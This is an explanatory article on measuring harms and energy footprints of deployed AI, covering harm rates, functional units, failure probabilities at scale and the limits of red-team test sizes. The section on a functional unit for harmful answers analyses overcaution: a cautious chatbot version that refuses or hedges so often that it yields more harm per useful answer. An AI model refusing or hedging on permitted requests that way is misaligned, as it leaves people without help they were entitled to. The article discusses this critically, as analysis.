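# Choosing units of analysis when measuring the harms of deployed AI systems

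## What does it mean to choose a unit of analysis for harm?

Choosing a unit of analysis for harm from artificial intelligence (AI) means deciding what to count or compare the harm by, for example per chatbot query, per user, per deployment (a system in service with its real users) or per industry. Public-health researchers, safety engineers and environmental scientists faced the same choice long before AI, such as whether to state mining deaths per worker or per ton of coal. The choice matters more than usual in AI because so many people use the same systems. General-purpose systems have reached billions of users since ChatGPT launched in 2022 (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). With that many users, a failure that is very rare per query can still happen many times a day.

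### An invented deployment

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with 100 million weekly users, who send an average of 20 messages each, or 2 billion a week in total. One answer in a million is seriously harmful, such as one that confidently tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. The company and the numbers are made up.

The chatbot then gives 2,000 seriously harmful answers a week. These go to just 500 people, an average of four each, so 1 user in 200,000 receives at least one in a given week. Suppose also that without the chatbot the same people would have received 1,600 equally harmful answers a week from search results, forums and badly informed friends. The chatbot therefore adds 400 a week.

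A company spokesperson who says "one in a million" and a critic who says "2,000 a week" or "more than 100,000 a year" can both be accurately describing the same harm.

### The parts of a harm figure

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) defines the numerator as the count of observed harms and the denominator as the number of opportunities for those harms to occur. A rate is the first divided by the second, and a bare count is the numerator alone. To interpret either a count or a rate, one has to know the event, the exposure, the period, the system boundary and, for some purposes, the baseline.

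The event is whatever counts as one harm. In the invented deployment it is a harmful answer, not a person who believed the answer or ended up in hospital, so the 2,000 gives no direct information about injuries. "Harmful answer" also needs a definition that two people could apply in the same way. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) treats every such figure as the amount of some concept in instances from a population, and argues that vagueness about any of these elements undermines the measurement. In one of its examples, a search chatbot may produce stereotypes, and evaluators who see only the chatbot's output may label that output differently from evaluators who also see the user's question. The population matters as much. If the aim is to learn how common stereotyping is in ordinary use, but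 the sample comes from red teaming (testers deliberately trying to provoke bad output), the estimate will be far too high.

The denominator of a harm rate is exposure, which Mengesha and colleagues define as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Without it, nobody can tell whether incidents doubled because systems got worse or because people used them more. There are usually several ways to measure exposure. In Santoro's example of AI in hospitals, one could divide adverse outcomes by the number of model outputs, the number of decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or the number of patient encounters in which an AI system was active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so dividing by outputs gives a far smaller rate than dividing by encounters, even though the same patients were injured. Each choice also implies, in Santoro's words, "a different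 theory of where responsibility lies".

Epidemiologists narrow the choice of denominator with a rule that it should include only the population at risk, meaning people who could in principle be counted in the numerator. The training course in epidemiology from the CDC, the US public-health agency, gives the example of ovarian cancer, for which the denominator should exclude men. Under this rule, if all the invented chatbot's harmful answers were replies to medical questions, and medical questions made up 1% of messages, the relevant exposure would be 20 million messages instead of 2 billion. The rate would be 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the headline figure, for the same number of harmful answers.

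A weekly count of harmful answers can be multiplied to estimate a yearly one, so 2,000 a week is 104,000 a year. The number of people affected cannot be scaled this way, because it depends on whether the same people are affected each week. If the same 500 users receive the harmful answers every week, then 500 people are affected over the year. If 500 new users receive them each week, the yearly number is 26,000. Assuming that the 100 million users stay the same throughout, the share affected in a year is therefore between 1 in 200,000 and about 1 in 3,800, and the weekly figure is not enough to determine where in that range it falls.

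The system boundary determines which processes and effects the figure includes. The 2,000 counts answers inside the company's own app. It omits the same model's answers in other firms' products, and it omits harm to a child whose parent follows the chatbot's advice. Environmental scientists also draw such boundaries, and pair them with a "functional unit", the fixed quantity of service to which they relate every burden. Research on AI ethics tends to draw the boundary narrowly, around the model and its output. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 academic papers and found that 57% assess the model, 43% its output, and only 25% the interaction between the user and the output (some measures fall under more than one heading). They also found little documentation of how the measures relate to harms that users experience. Their database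 searches stopped in August 2023, so newer work may do better.

The baseline is the situation without the system. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a scenario where nobody uses a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. It then estimates the risk that such models add. The method works less well for scenarios where AI itself escapes human control, because they have no version without AI to compare against.

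Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that makes most of these choices explicit: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" For "Among people who message the chatbot, how many receive a seriously harmful answer per week?", the count is 500. If the subject is changed to answers to users' messages, the count of seriously harmful ones is 2,000. The template has no slot for a baseline, although its designers say that a full analysis must subtract any harm that AI prevents by displacing other causes.

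### Four framings

Four ways of framing harm recur in arguments about AI. The per-query rate is the share of all outputs in a period that are harmful, here one in a million. The per-user rate is the share of people using the system in a stated period who encounter the harm at least once, here 1 in 200,000 per week. Aggregate harm is the total over a whole deployment, industry or population in a period, here 2,000 harmful answers a week. Marginal risk, here 400 answers a week, is the risk with the system minus the risk in a stated baseline. Absolute risk is the risk with the system before any baseline is subtracted.

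The marginal framing differs somewhat from the others, because an analyst can subtract a baseline from any of them. The 400 additional harmful answers are a marginal aggregate. Dividing them by 2 billion messages gives a marginal per-query rate of one additional harmful answer in 5 million. The marginal per-user figure could be zero if each of the 500 people would have met at least one harmful answer elsewhere in the same week, because the chatbot would then add 400 harmful answers without affecting anyone new. "The marginal risk" is therefore ambiguous unless the analyst specifies whether it is an aggregate, per-query or per-user figure.

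Suppose the company then releases a version that halves the per-query rate, to one harmful answer in 2 million. The new version is also more useful, and messages triple to 6 billion a week. Harmful answers rise to 3,000 a week.

| Framing | First version | New version | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per query | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million | How likely is a given answer to be harmful? |
| Per user, per week | 1 in 200,000 | About 1 in 133,000 if the number of users stays the same; 1 in 400,000 if it triples | How likely is a user to meet a harmful answer this week? |
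| Aggregate, per week | 2,000 | 3,000 | How many harmful answers occur? |
| Marginal, per week | 400 more than the baseline | 1,400 more if the baseline stays at 1,600; 1,800 fewer if it triples | What would change if the system were not there? |

The per-query and aggregate rows need no further assumptions, and they show harm per query falling while total harm rises. An engineer who asks whether the model has improved should use the per-query figure, by which it has. A health service that expects to treat a fixed share of the cases should use the aggregate, because it will need 50% more capacity. Mengesha and colleagues would classify the new version as "Mitigating", which means that harm per exposure is falling while exposure rises, and they warn that absolute harm can still be large and growing in such cases.

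The per-user and marginal rows cannot be filled in without more facts. Suppose each affected person still receives four harmful answers, so 750 people are affected each week. Each user's risk is higher than before if the same 100 million users talk to the chatbot three times as much, but lower if the extra messages come from 200 million new users. The marginal figure depends on where people would otherwise have taken the extra questions. If they would not have asked them at all, the baseline stays at 1,600 harmful answers a week and the system adds 1,400. If they would have taken them all to the old sources, and those sources had kept their old error rate, the baseline rises to 4,800, and the chatbot's 3,000 harmful answers are 1,800 fewer than people would otherwise have received.

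### Absolute and relative differences

Comparing two versions of a system, or a system and its baseline, also requires choosing between absolute and relative differences. The absolute difference is one figure minus the other, and the relative difference is that gap as a share of the starting figure. The new version cuts the per-query rate by one harmful answer per 2 million messages in absolute terms, or by 50% in relative terms. The number of harmful answers has meanwhile risen by 1,000 a week, or 50%, so "half the risk" and "half as much harm again" are both correct descriptions of the same update.

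Relative differences sound larger when the starting risk is small, and they don't tell readers how large that risk is. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a real BBC News story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some visitors read that eating mushrooms lowered the chance of impairment by 50%. Others read that 9 in 100 frequent mushroom eaters had a diagnosis, against 19 in 100 among people who ate few. Among the 1,093 readers in the analysis, those who saw only the percentage gave median guesses close to the true figures, at 17 in 100 for the higher risk and 9 in 100 for the lower. Their individual guesses were much less accurate. The typical guess at the higher risk missed by 11 points, while the typical reader of the other version made no error. The second group only had to remember numbers that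 the first group had to infer, but newspaper readers who see only a relative risk have to infer them too. The format can also affect decisions. The paper cites an earlier study in which 94% of doctors judged a drug effective when they saw its benefit as a relative reduction in deaths, and 68% when they saw the same benefit as 2 percentage points.

### Who picks the framing

The choice of measure "depends on values and not only on science", according to *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a 1989 National Academies chapter on communicating risk. In its best-known example, accidental deaths per ton of American coal fell sharply between 1950 and 1970, while accidental deaths per employee rose slightly, because mechanised mines needed fewer workers for the same output. A government that wants a given amount of coal has reason to look at deaths per ton, while a union leader has reason to look at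 deaths per employee. Even a plain count of deaths involves a judgement, since it gives the same weight to the old and the young, and to people who chose the danger and people who did not.

Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, use the same mines to argue that there is often no right or wrong frame, only different ones. This is true of the figures in isolation, but much less so once someone has a particular decision to make. For example, the per-ton rate is the wrong number for a miner deciding whether to stay in the job.

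The party that reports a harm figure usually chooses the unit of analysis, and it may have a stake in the result. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, observe that it leaves open which event the probability refers to. The chance that a single interaction causes harm is usually low, but the chance that at least one does so during a year is much higher. The Act also lets companies assess for themselves whether certain systems escape the high-risk category, and Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company adopts whichever interpretation suits it. A company could even gain by collecting less data, if it then assigns zero probability to harms it has never observed. They describe an incentive but do not document a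 company that has acted on it.

They propose requiring estimates under several interpretations. For the invented chatbot, much of this would take almost no work. If a company publishes both "one in a million" and "2 billion messages a week", any reader can calculate the 2,000. The 500 people and the 1,600 answers from elsewhere are harder to estimate. Counting the people requires the company to link harmful answers to accounts, and counting the answers from elsewhere requires someone to study what people would have done without the chatbot.

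## What is a functional unit, and what does a footprint per query leave out?

Life cycle assessment (LCA) is the standard method for adding up a product's environmental burdens from raw materials to disposal, and the international standards ISO 14040 and ISO 14044 set out the procedure. The analyst begins by choosing what to divide the footprint by. This is the functional unit, the service that every alternative in the comparison has to deliver. UTC's *Functional unit and reference flow*, a teaching page from a French technical university, gives the example of comparing a car with a bus by the burden of moving one person 10 kilometres. The bus looks worse per kilometre driven because it burns more fuel, but a reasonably full bus looks better per person moved.

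Once the functional unit is fixed, the analyst works out the reference flow, which is the amount of each product needed to deliver it. In an example from a Danish guideline, *The Product, Functional Unit and Reference Flows in LCA*, the functional unit is lighting 10 square metres at 3,000 lux for 50,000 hours with daylight-coloured light. The reference flow is 15 bulbs of 10,000 lumens that each last 10,000 hours. (A lux is one lumen per square metre, so the area needs three bulbs at a time, and five sets of three cover the 50,000 hours.) If a rival bulb is just as bright and lasts 25,000 hours, but causes twice the burden to manufacture, a comparison per bulb favours the ordinary one. But only six rival bulbs are needed to deliver the same light, so their manufacturing burden equals that of 12 ordinary bulbs, 20% less than the 15 they replace.

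Farming shows how the choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Organic farms usually harvest less per hectare than conventional farms. In an invented example, a conventional wheat farm harvests 8 tonnes per hectare and leaks 40 kilograms of nitrogen into nearby water, while an organic one harvests 5 tonnes and leaks 30 kilograms. The organic farm pollutes 25% less per hectare but 20% more per tonne of wheat, at 6 kilograms against 5. A water company with a reservoir beside a fixed area of farmland has reason to use the per-hectare figure. A government that wants the same amount of bread should use the per-tonne figure, because growing 8 tonnes organically would take 1.6 hectares and leak 48 kilograms instead of 40.

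A chatbot query is a unit of activity, like a hectare of farmed wheat. Two queries can yield very different amounts of useful help, just as two hectares can yield different amounts of wheat.

### Tokens of stated quality and speed

Engineers often state the energy use of a language model per token, the word or piece of a word that the model produces at each step. Tokens are easy to count, but a token in a useless answer counts as much as one in a good answer, so the measure favors models that use little energy to produce poor text. *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving* (Wu, Hua and Ding, 2025) presents a framework called FUEL to correct for this.

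FUEL has four steps. First, the analyst picks the models, the one feature that will vary between them (such as size or hardware) and the constraints that will stay fixed. Second, the analyst uses these constraints to define the functional unit. In one example, the unit is a token that a model generates while handling five requests a second, in an answer with a quality score of 10. The answer's first token must arrive within a second and each later one within 200 milliseconds, which is about reading speed. The quality score comes from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Third, the analyst runs the models and records their speed, power use and quality scores. Fourth, the analyst divides total carbon emissions, including a share of the emissions from making the hardware, by the number of tokens that met every constraint. The total still includes emissions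 from tokens that fell short.

Suppose a small model emits 1 gram of carbon dioxide per thousand tokens and a large one emits 1.5 grams. If 40% of the small model's tokens and 90% of the large model's meet the constraints, the small model emits 2.5 grams per thousand acceptable tokens and the large one emits about 1.7.

Wu and colleagues found such reversals when they compared versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At one request a second and a low quality bar, the smaller versions emitted less per functional unit. At the highest bar, the largest version emitted least, and the smallest emitted more than 1.8 times as much. Above four requests a second, the largest version could no longer answer fast enough, so the 14-billion-parameter version became the lowest-emission choice for high-quality text.

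The second case study examined quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and computation. Compressing only the parameters to 4 bits cut emissions by over 20% for the smallest Qwen at one request a second, but never reduced them for the largest. Compressing both the parameters and the intermediate results to 8 bits consistently reduced emissions. In the third study, on hardware, newer chips performed better but were not always greener, because manufacturing them causes more emissions.

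Wu and colleagues ran each experiment once, on models far smaller than those behind today's leading chatbots, so the general pattern is more useful than the exact percentages. Their unit also doesn't account for differences in length. A model that needs 500 acceptable tokens to say what another says in 100 is credited with five times as many functional units for the same help. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) cites a test with a larger difference, in which the model Phi-4 produced 378 tokens and its "reasoning" version, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, produced 6,780 on the same task. Such models are sometimes less accurate as well.

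A completed task is closer than a query to what users want. *Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) divides the energy of all attempts, including failures, by the number of goals that end in a correct result. In one run, an AI agent (a model that plans, uses tools and retries without further instruction) failed twice at a logic problem and then solved it, using 487 joules over 21 calls to the model. Energy per call was about 23 joules, and the successful attempt used 159 joules. Reporting only those two figures would leave out the two-thirds of the energy that the failed attempts used.

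This choice of unit also affects which model an engineer would pick. Across 11,621 goals, ranking models by energy per successful goal instead of energy per submitted goal changed which model ranked first in 6 of 14 rankings. In a test of tool use, Granite 8B finished all 30 tasks but got none right, so its energy per successful task was undefined even though its energy per finished task could be calculated.

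### The footprints that companies disclose

Companies that publish footprints for their chatbots rarely report them per successful task or anything similar. The most detailed disclosure from a large provider is *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, about as much as nine seconds of television. The prompt also caused emissions of 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e, which counts other greenhouse gases by their warming effect relative to carbon dioxide) and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water.

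The system boundary covers the specialised AI chips (0.14 Wh), the processors and memory around them (0.06 Wh), idle machines on standby (0.02 Wh), and cooling and other overheads (0.02 Wh). It excludes training, users' own devices and the networks outside Google's data centres. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the active AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, the same prompt came to 0.10 Wh. They call their functional unit "one serving AI computer", which in LCA terms is equipment rather than a service. They don't state the prompt's length or difficulty, or the quality of the answer.

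The French company Mistral took a broader approach in 2025 with a life cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a 400-token answer caused 1.14 grams of CO2e and used 45 millilitres of water, while training and 18 months of operation together caused 20.4 kilotonnes of CO2e. That total equals the emissions of about 18 billion such answers. If the model had given 5 billion answers, the total would come to about 4 grams per answer, more than three times the published figure. Readers therefore need the per-answer figure, the total and the number of answers.

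Mistral's per-answer emissions figure is 38 times Google's, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the companies counted different things for different kinds of answer and bought different electricity. OpenAI's figure is even harder to compare, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave no method or boundary when he wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh.

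The newest figures come mostly from smaller providers and outside analysts. Google's sustainability pages in 2026 still relied on the comparison between May 2024 and May 2025. In July 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates the energy of closed models by matching them to open models that behave similarly on known hardware. Its boundary includes building the data centre. In October, the Swedish provider Berget AI began showing customers the emissions of each request.

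A query's emissions also depend heavily on location. In Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026), a typical request to the open model Kimi K3 causes about 0.4 grams of carbon dioxide in Sweden and 3.2 grams in Texas, on identical hardware. These figures are location-based, which means they use the average emissions of the local grid. Google's 0.03 grams is market-based, meaning it credits the company for clean electricity it has contracted to buy, wherever that electricity is generated. For 2024, Google's market-based rate was 94 grams per kilowatt-hour and its location-based rate was 345. At the higher rate, the median Gemini prompt would cause about 0.09 grams instead of 0.03 for the same energy use. Location-based accounting gives a better idea of what nearby power stations are burning, but it doesn't reward a company for paying for clean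 power.

### Short answers, agent tasks and the median

Published estimates of the energy used for a chatbot answer differ by a factor of 100, even before carbon is considered. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them all to include the server and the data centre's overheads but exclude idle machines and hardware manufacture. After this adjustment, most of the disagreement came from differences in the models and their tasks. Five estimates for the standard version of a major chatbot, or for a typical large deployment, lay between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, while the gaps between kinds of task were far larger.

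| Task | Typical energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Compared with a short chat answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | About 4 times |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | About 9 times |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | About 14 times |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | About 360 times |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | About 440 times |

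The evidence is weakest for agents. The 150 Wh figure comes from one person, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (August 2026). Over eight weeks, Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts into the coding agent Claude Code, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and used around 170 kWh, with a plausible range of 70 to 330. About 96% of the tokens were the agent re-reading its own earlier context, and no AI company discloses how much energy that takes. Hausfather's typical session used about 600 Wh, while another analyst, Simon Couch, put a typical coding session at 41 Wh. Hausfather compares counting prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips instead of the distance.

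In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) also found a wide spread when they modelled 30 systems from their response speeds and likely hardware. They estimated 0.42 Wh for a short query to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, and roughly 30 Wh for a long prompt to the most demanding reasoning models. They then estimated that 700 million GPT-4o queries a day would use as much electricity in a year as 35,000 American homes. At 0.42 Wh per query, that many queries would use only as much as about 10,000 homes, so they must have assumed longer queries or more of them.

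This kind of multiplication goes wrong more often when the per-query figure is a median. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, which pulls the mean far above what a typical user causes. They ranked Gemini's models by average energy per prompt and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. The published number can therefore fall sharply when a lighter model starts serving the middle prompt, even if the heaviest prompts use as much energy as before.

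The invented chatbot from the previous section handles 2 billion messages a week, which use 0.68 gigawatt-hours (GWh) at 0.34 Wh each. Suppose the company adds an agent, and each of its 100 million users gives it one task a week at 150 Wh. The tasks make up under 5% of all requests, so the median request still uses 0.34 Wh, and the company could truthfully say that its typical footprint had not changed. But the agent adds 15 GWh a week, which raises total energy use 23-fold and the mean from 0.34 to about 7.5 Wh per request. The total can be calculated by multiplying the number of requests by the mean, but not by the median.

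### One person's use and the industry's total

*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report from the International Energy Agency, estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year. It projects 950 TWh by 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand. These totals include data centres that do no AI work, but use by AI-focused ones grew faster, by 50% in 2025. The invented chatbot's messages, without the agent, would use 0.035 TWh a year, less than 0.01% of the 2025 total.

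Some writers conclude from the per-query figures that individuals needn't worry. Ostrovsky calculates that an average American household would have to send over 400 chatbot messages a day to raise its energy use by 1%. Hausfather cites Andy Masley and Hannah Ritchie for a similar view, and puts one chat prompt at about 1/150,000 of an average American's daily emissions. These are the relevant comparisons for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot a question, and guilt about the electricity would be misplaced.

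Others object that a person's share of almost anything is small, while the climate responds to total emissions. The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) argues that most of the climate benefits credited to AI come from older, lighter kinds of AI, and that these benefits are far smaller than the growth in energy use from generative AI. Google's record lends this objection some support. The energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, yet Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's electricity use, water use and emissions all reached record levels in 2025. Its AI infrastructure grew faster than the efficiency of its data centres improved.

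People who call personal AI use trivial are right about ordinary chat, even when all users are counted together. The IEA estimates that if simple AI queries replaced every conventional web search in the world, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. Bahi calculates that a billion short answers a day would draw about 14 megawatts on average, a small fraction of one large power station's output. Both estimates leave out training, but they make it implausible that short questions account for much of the growth in data centres' electricity use.

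The argument is much weaker for agents. Bahi also considers a billion people who each send 20 short messages and delegate ten coding tasks a day. Their use would draw about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as the average projected for all the world's data centres in 2026. This scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and it ignores future efficiency gains, but ten tasks a day is realistic for a heavy user today. Hausfather's own use would come to about 370 kilograms of CO2e over a year, or 2% of an average American's footprint. That is modest for one person but would be significant if a large part of the workforce did the same.

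A global total can also mislead, because it hides where the harm occurs. Ostrovsky reports that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near an xAI data centre after the company installed gas turbines. Dividing that pollution by the world's queries, or adding it to the world's emissions, would make the local increase impossible to see. A resident would want to know the exposure per person in the neighbourhood.

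### Assessing the whole life cycle

Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should assess each model over its whole life, because per-query figures and data-centre totals both leave gaps. They say that per-query figures cover only one stage and miss how reducing the footprint of one stage can increase that of another. A reasoning model, for example, may need less specialised training but more computation for every answer. Projections for the whole industry start from chip shipments, so a developer cannot use them to tell whether a particular design choice reduced a model's footprint.

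The paper gives a formula for the cost of one functional unit, which is the sum of three parts:

- the direct cost of running the model once
- the cost of manufacturing the hardware, multiplied by the share of the hardware's lifespan that the run takes up
- the cost of experiments and training, divided by the number of times anyone will ever run the model

The last part of the formula requires a guess about the future. Fernandez and colleagues applied the formula to OLMo 2, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that the result depended heavily on the model's total number of uses until that number reached tens of billions. A company that expects its model to be popular can therefore report a lower footprint per query than one that doesn't, even if both use the same technology.

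Fernandez and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that a full assessment is unnecessary when a single stage dominates. Google and Meta have reported that running models takes 60% and 70% of their AI power, respectively, but that leaves 30 to 40% for everything else. Epoch AI's estimates, which Ostrovsky reports, suggest that development is also easy to undercount, since final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development computing at each of three AI companies. Another objection is that improving efficiency will solve the problem, but they reply that greater efficiency tends to increase use. A more practical objection is that companies keep the necessary data secret. Fernandez and colleagues suggest using averages and secondary sources in the meantime, which is reasonable for rough estimates but not precise enough for a close comparison between two models.

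Their proposal improves the measurement of impacts more than the choice of functional unit. The functional unit in their example is a batch of processed requests, which doesn't specify how difficult the requests are or how good the answers must be. They say elsewhere that functional units should reflect the performance a use requires. Without that requirement, even a full life cycle assessment could favour a model that has a small footprint but gives bad answers.

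### A functional unit for harmful answers

The usual measure of harm, harmful answers per query, has the same weakness as energy per query. A chatbot that refuses every request or replies only with pleasantries gets a perfect score. A functional unit for harm would be a completed task of stated quality, such as "one medical question from an ordinary user, answered correctly and clearly enough to act on". The reference flow would be the number of messages needed to complete the task.

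In the invented deployment, 1 in 10,000 answers to medical questions is seriously harmful. Suppose 80% of the chatbot's answers to these questions meet the standard. The chatbot then needs 1.25 million messages to give a million good answers, and it also gives 125 harmful ones. The company then releases a more cautious version that halves the rate of harmful answers to 1 in 20,000, but it refuses or hedges so often that only 25% of its answers meet the standard. This version needs 4 million messages to give a million good answers, and it also gives 200 harmful ones. It therefore causes 60% more harm for the same amount of useful help, even though its rate of harm per message is half as high.

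This calculation assumes that people keep asking until they get a good answer. If they give up after one refusal, the cautious version gives fewer harmful answers in total, but it also leaves many people without the information they wanted. Some of them will look elsewhere, and the harm they meet there belongs in the comparison too.

The definition would also need a fixed mix of requests, because otherwise a chatbot that gets harder questions will look worse than an equally good one that gets easy ones. It would need a severity threshold for harm, and a test of success that does not rely on the user's satisfaction, since people can be pleased with a dangerous answer. Like the energy measure of Panigrahy and colleagues, it should include every failed attempt in the total for the eventual success. That includes harmful answers that a later message corrects, because a user may act before the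 correction arrives.

A functional unit based on successful answers would also have to exclude requests from people who want to cause harm. When someone asks for help with a poisoning, a correct and clear answer is itself the harm. Dividing harm by successful answers would count that answer as a success, so the systems most helpful to such people would still get respectable scores.

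## How does a tiny failure rate per query become a near-certainty across a deployment?

The invented chatbot gives one seriously harmful answer in a million. Most of its users will never see one, but the company can be almost sure that somebody will see one today. To work out the odds, suppose that every answer has the same chance p of being harmful, and that answers are independent, so that one harmful answer makes another neither more nor less likely. One answer is then harmless with probability 1 − p, two answers are both harmless with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n answers are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them is harmful is whatever remains:

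1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million, the chance grows like this:

| Answers | Roughly equal to | Expected harmful answers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One user's messages for a year | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 30 seconds of the chatbot's traffic | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 5 minutes of traffic | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 15 minutes of traffic | 3 | 95% |
| 2 billion | A week of traffic | 2,000 | Almost exactly 100% |

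If a model answers n queries and each has a probability p of failure, the expected number of failures is n × p. When this number is small, it almost equals the chance of at least one failure, so the two are easy to confuse. In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put the chance of at least one harmful output at about 1 for a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. The expected number of harmful outputs per day is 1, but the chance of at least one is only 63%, because some days bring two or three and 37% of days bring none.

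The chance of at least one failure is the right measure when a single failure would be a catastrophe. For ordinary harms at this scale, it is nearly useless. The chatbot's first version gave 2,000 harmful answers a week and its second gave 3,000, but the chance of at least one was practically 100% for both. To bring that weekly chance down to 5%, the company would need a failure rate of about 1 in 39 billion. Few harms require a rate that low, and the acceptable rate depends on what regulators and safety engineers will tolerate.

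The same arithmetic applies within a single request to an agent. If an agent makes 300 tool calls to finish a task, and each call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing damage, about 3% of tasks will include some damage. A developer who measures damage per call will report a rate about 300 times lower than a customer who measures it per task.

### What a clean test can rule out

Developers want to know p before release, but when p is tiny, a test of practical size usually finds no failures. That result rules out little, as the formula also shows. A model with failure rate p passes n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

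A thousand tests without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, the hypothetical chatbot's 2 billion weekly messages would produce 6 million failures a week.

The 6 million is an upper bound, not an estimate. If the true rate were higher than 0.3%, a test of this size would have found a failure at least 95% of the time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard exact method gives a lower bound of zero whenever testers see no harmful samples, so the clean test is compatible with anything from no failures to 6 million a week. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning that seeing no events does not show zero risk to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

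Real safety tests are often about this size or smaller. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, leaves room for a failure rate as high as 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the limit falls to 0.14%. A model that fails on one in 1,000 prompts would complete a 313-prompt test with no failures 73% of the time.

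Showing that a model's failure rate is one in a million or less takes about 3 million answers without a failure, and a model whose true rate is exactly one in a million would pass this test only 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model would need a true rate of about 1 in 58 million. So to prove that a model meets a limit, a developer needs either a model far better than the limit or a much larger test.

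Kaur, who works for the research arm of a security vendor, does not conclude that benchmarks are worthless. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model fails 1% of the time or half as often, a run of 458 prompts without a failure is strong evidence, shifting the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. If the question is whether the model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, a clean run of 520 barely shifts the odds, because both models would usually pass. Even a clean run of 100,000 prompts shifts the odds less than twofold if the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000 and the lower rate is half that. The invented chatbot's failure rate is far below that threshold.

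An attempt by a skilled attacker can provide more evidence about a model's safety than a benchmark prompt. In an illustration with made-up rates, Kaur considers a red-teaming method that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones. One unsuccessful attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure on a benchmark where the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the safe model once in 2,000. But this is evidence about whether someone can make the model fail, and a health service planning for next week's cases needs to know how often it fails in ordinary use.

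All these limits also assume that the tests resemble real traffic. The 6 million figure holds only if the company drew its 1,000 test messages at random from what users send. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### When failures cluster

The hypothetical chatbot's failures are not independent. If they fell at random, the 2,000 harmful answers a week would reach almost 2,000 different people, or 1 user in 50,000. They reach only 500, perhaps because those people keep asking about the same medicine.

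When failures are clustered in a few users, an audit is less likely to find any. Suppose an auditor reads every message that 50,000 randomly chosen users sent in a week, a million messages in all. If failures are independent, the auditor has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If they are confined to 1 user in 200,000, the chance is 22%, although an auditor who finds one failure will probably find several. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. Clusters can also span many users. A faulty update, or a news event that leads thousands of people to ask the chatbot the same question, could cause tens of thousands of failures in one week after weeks with almost none.

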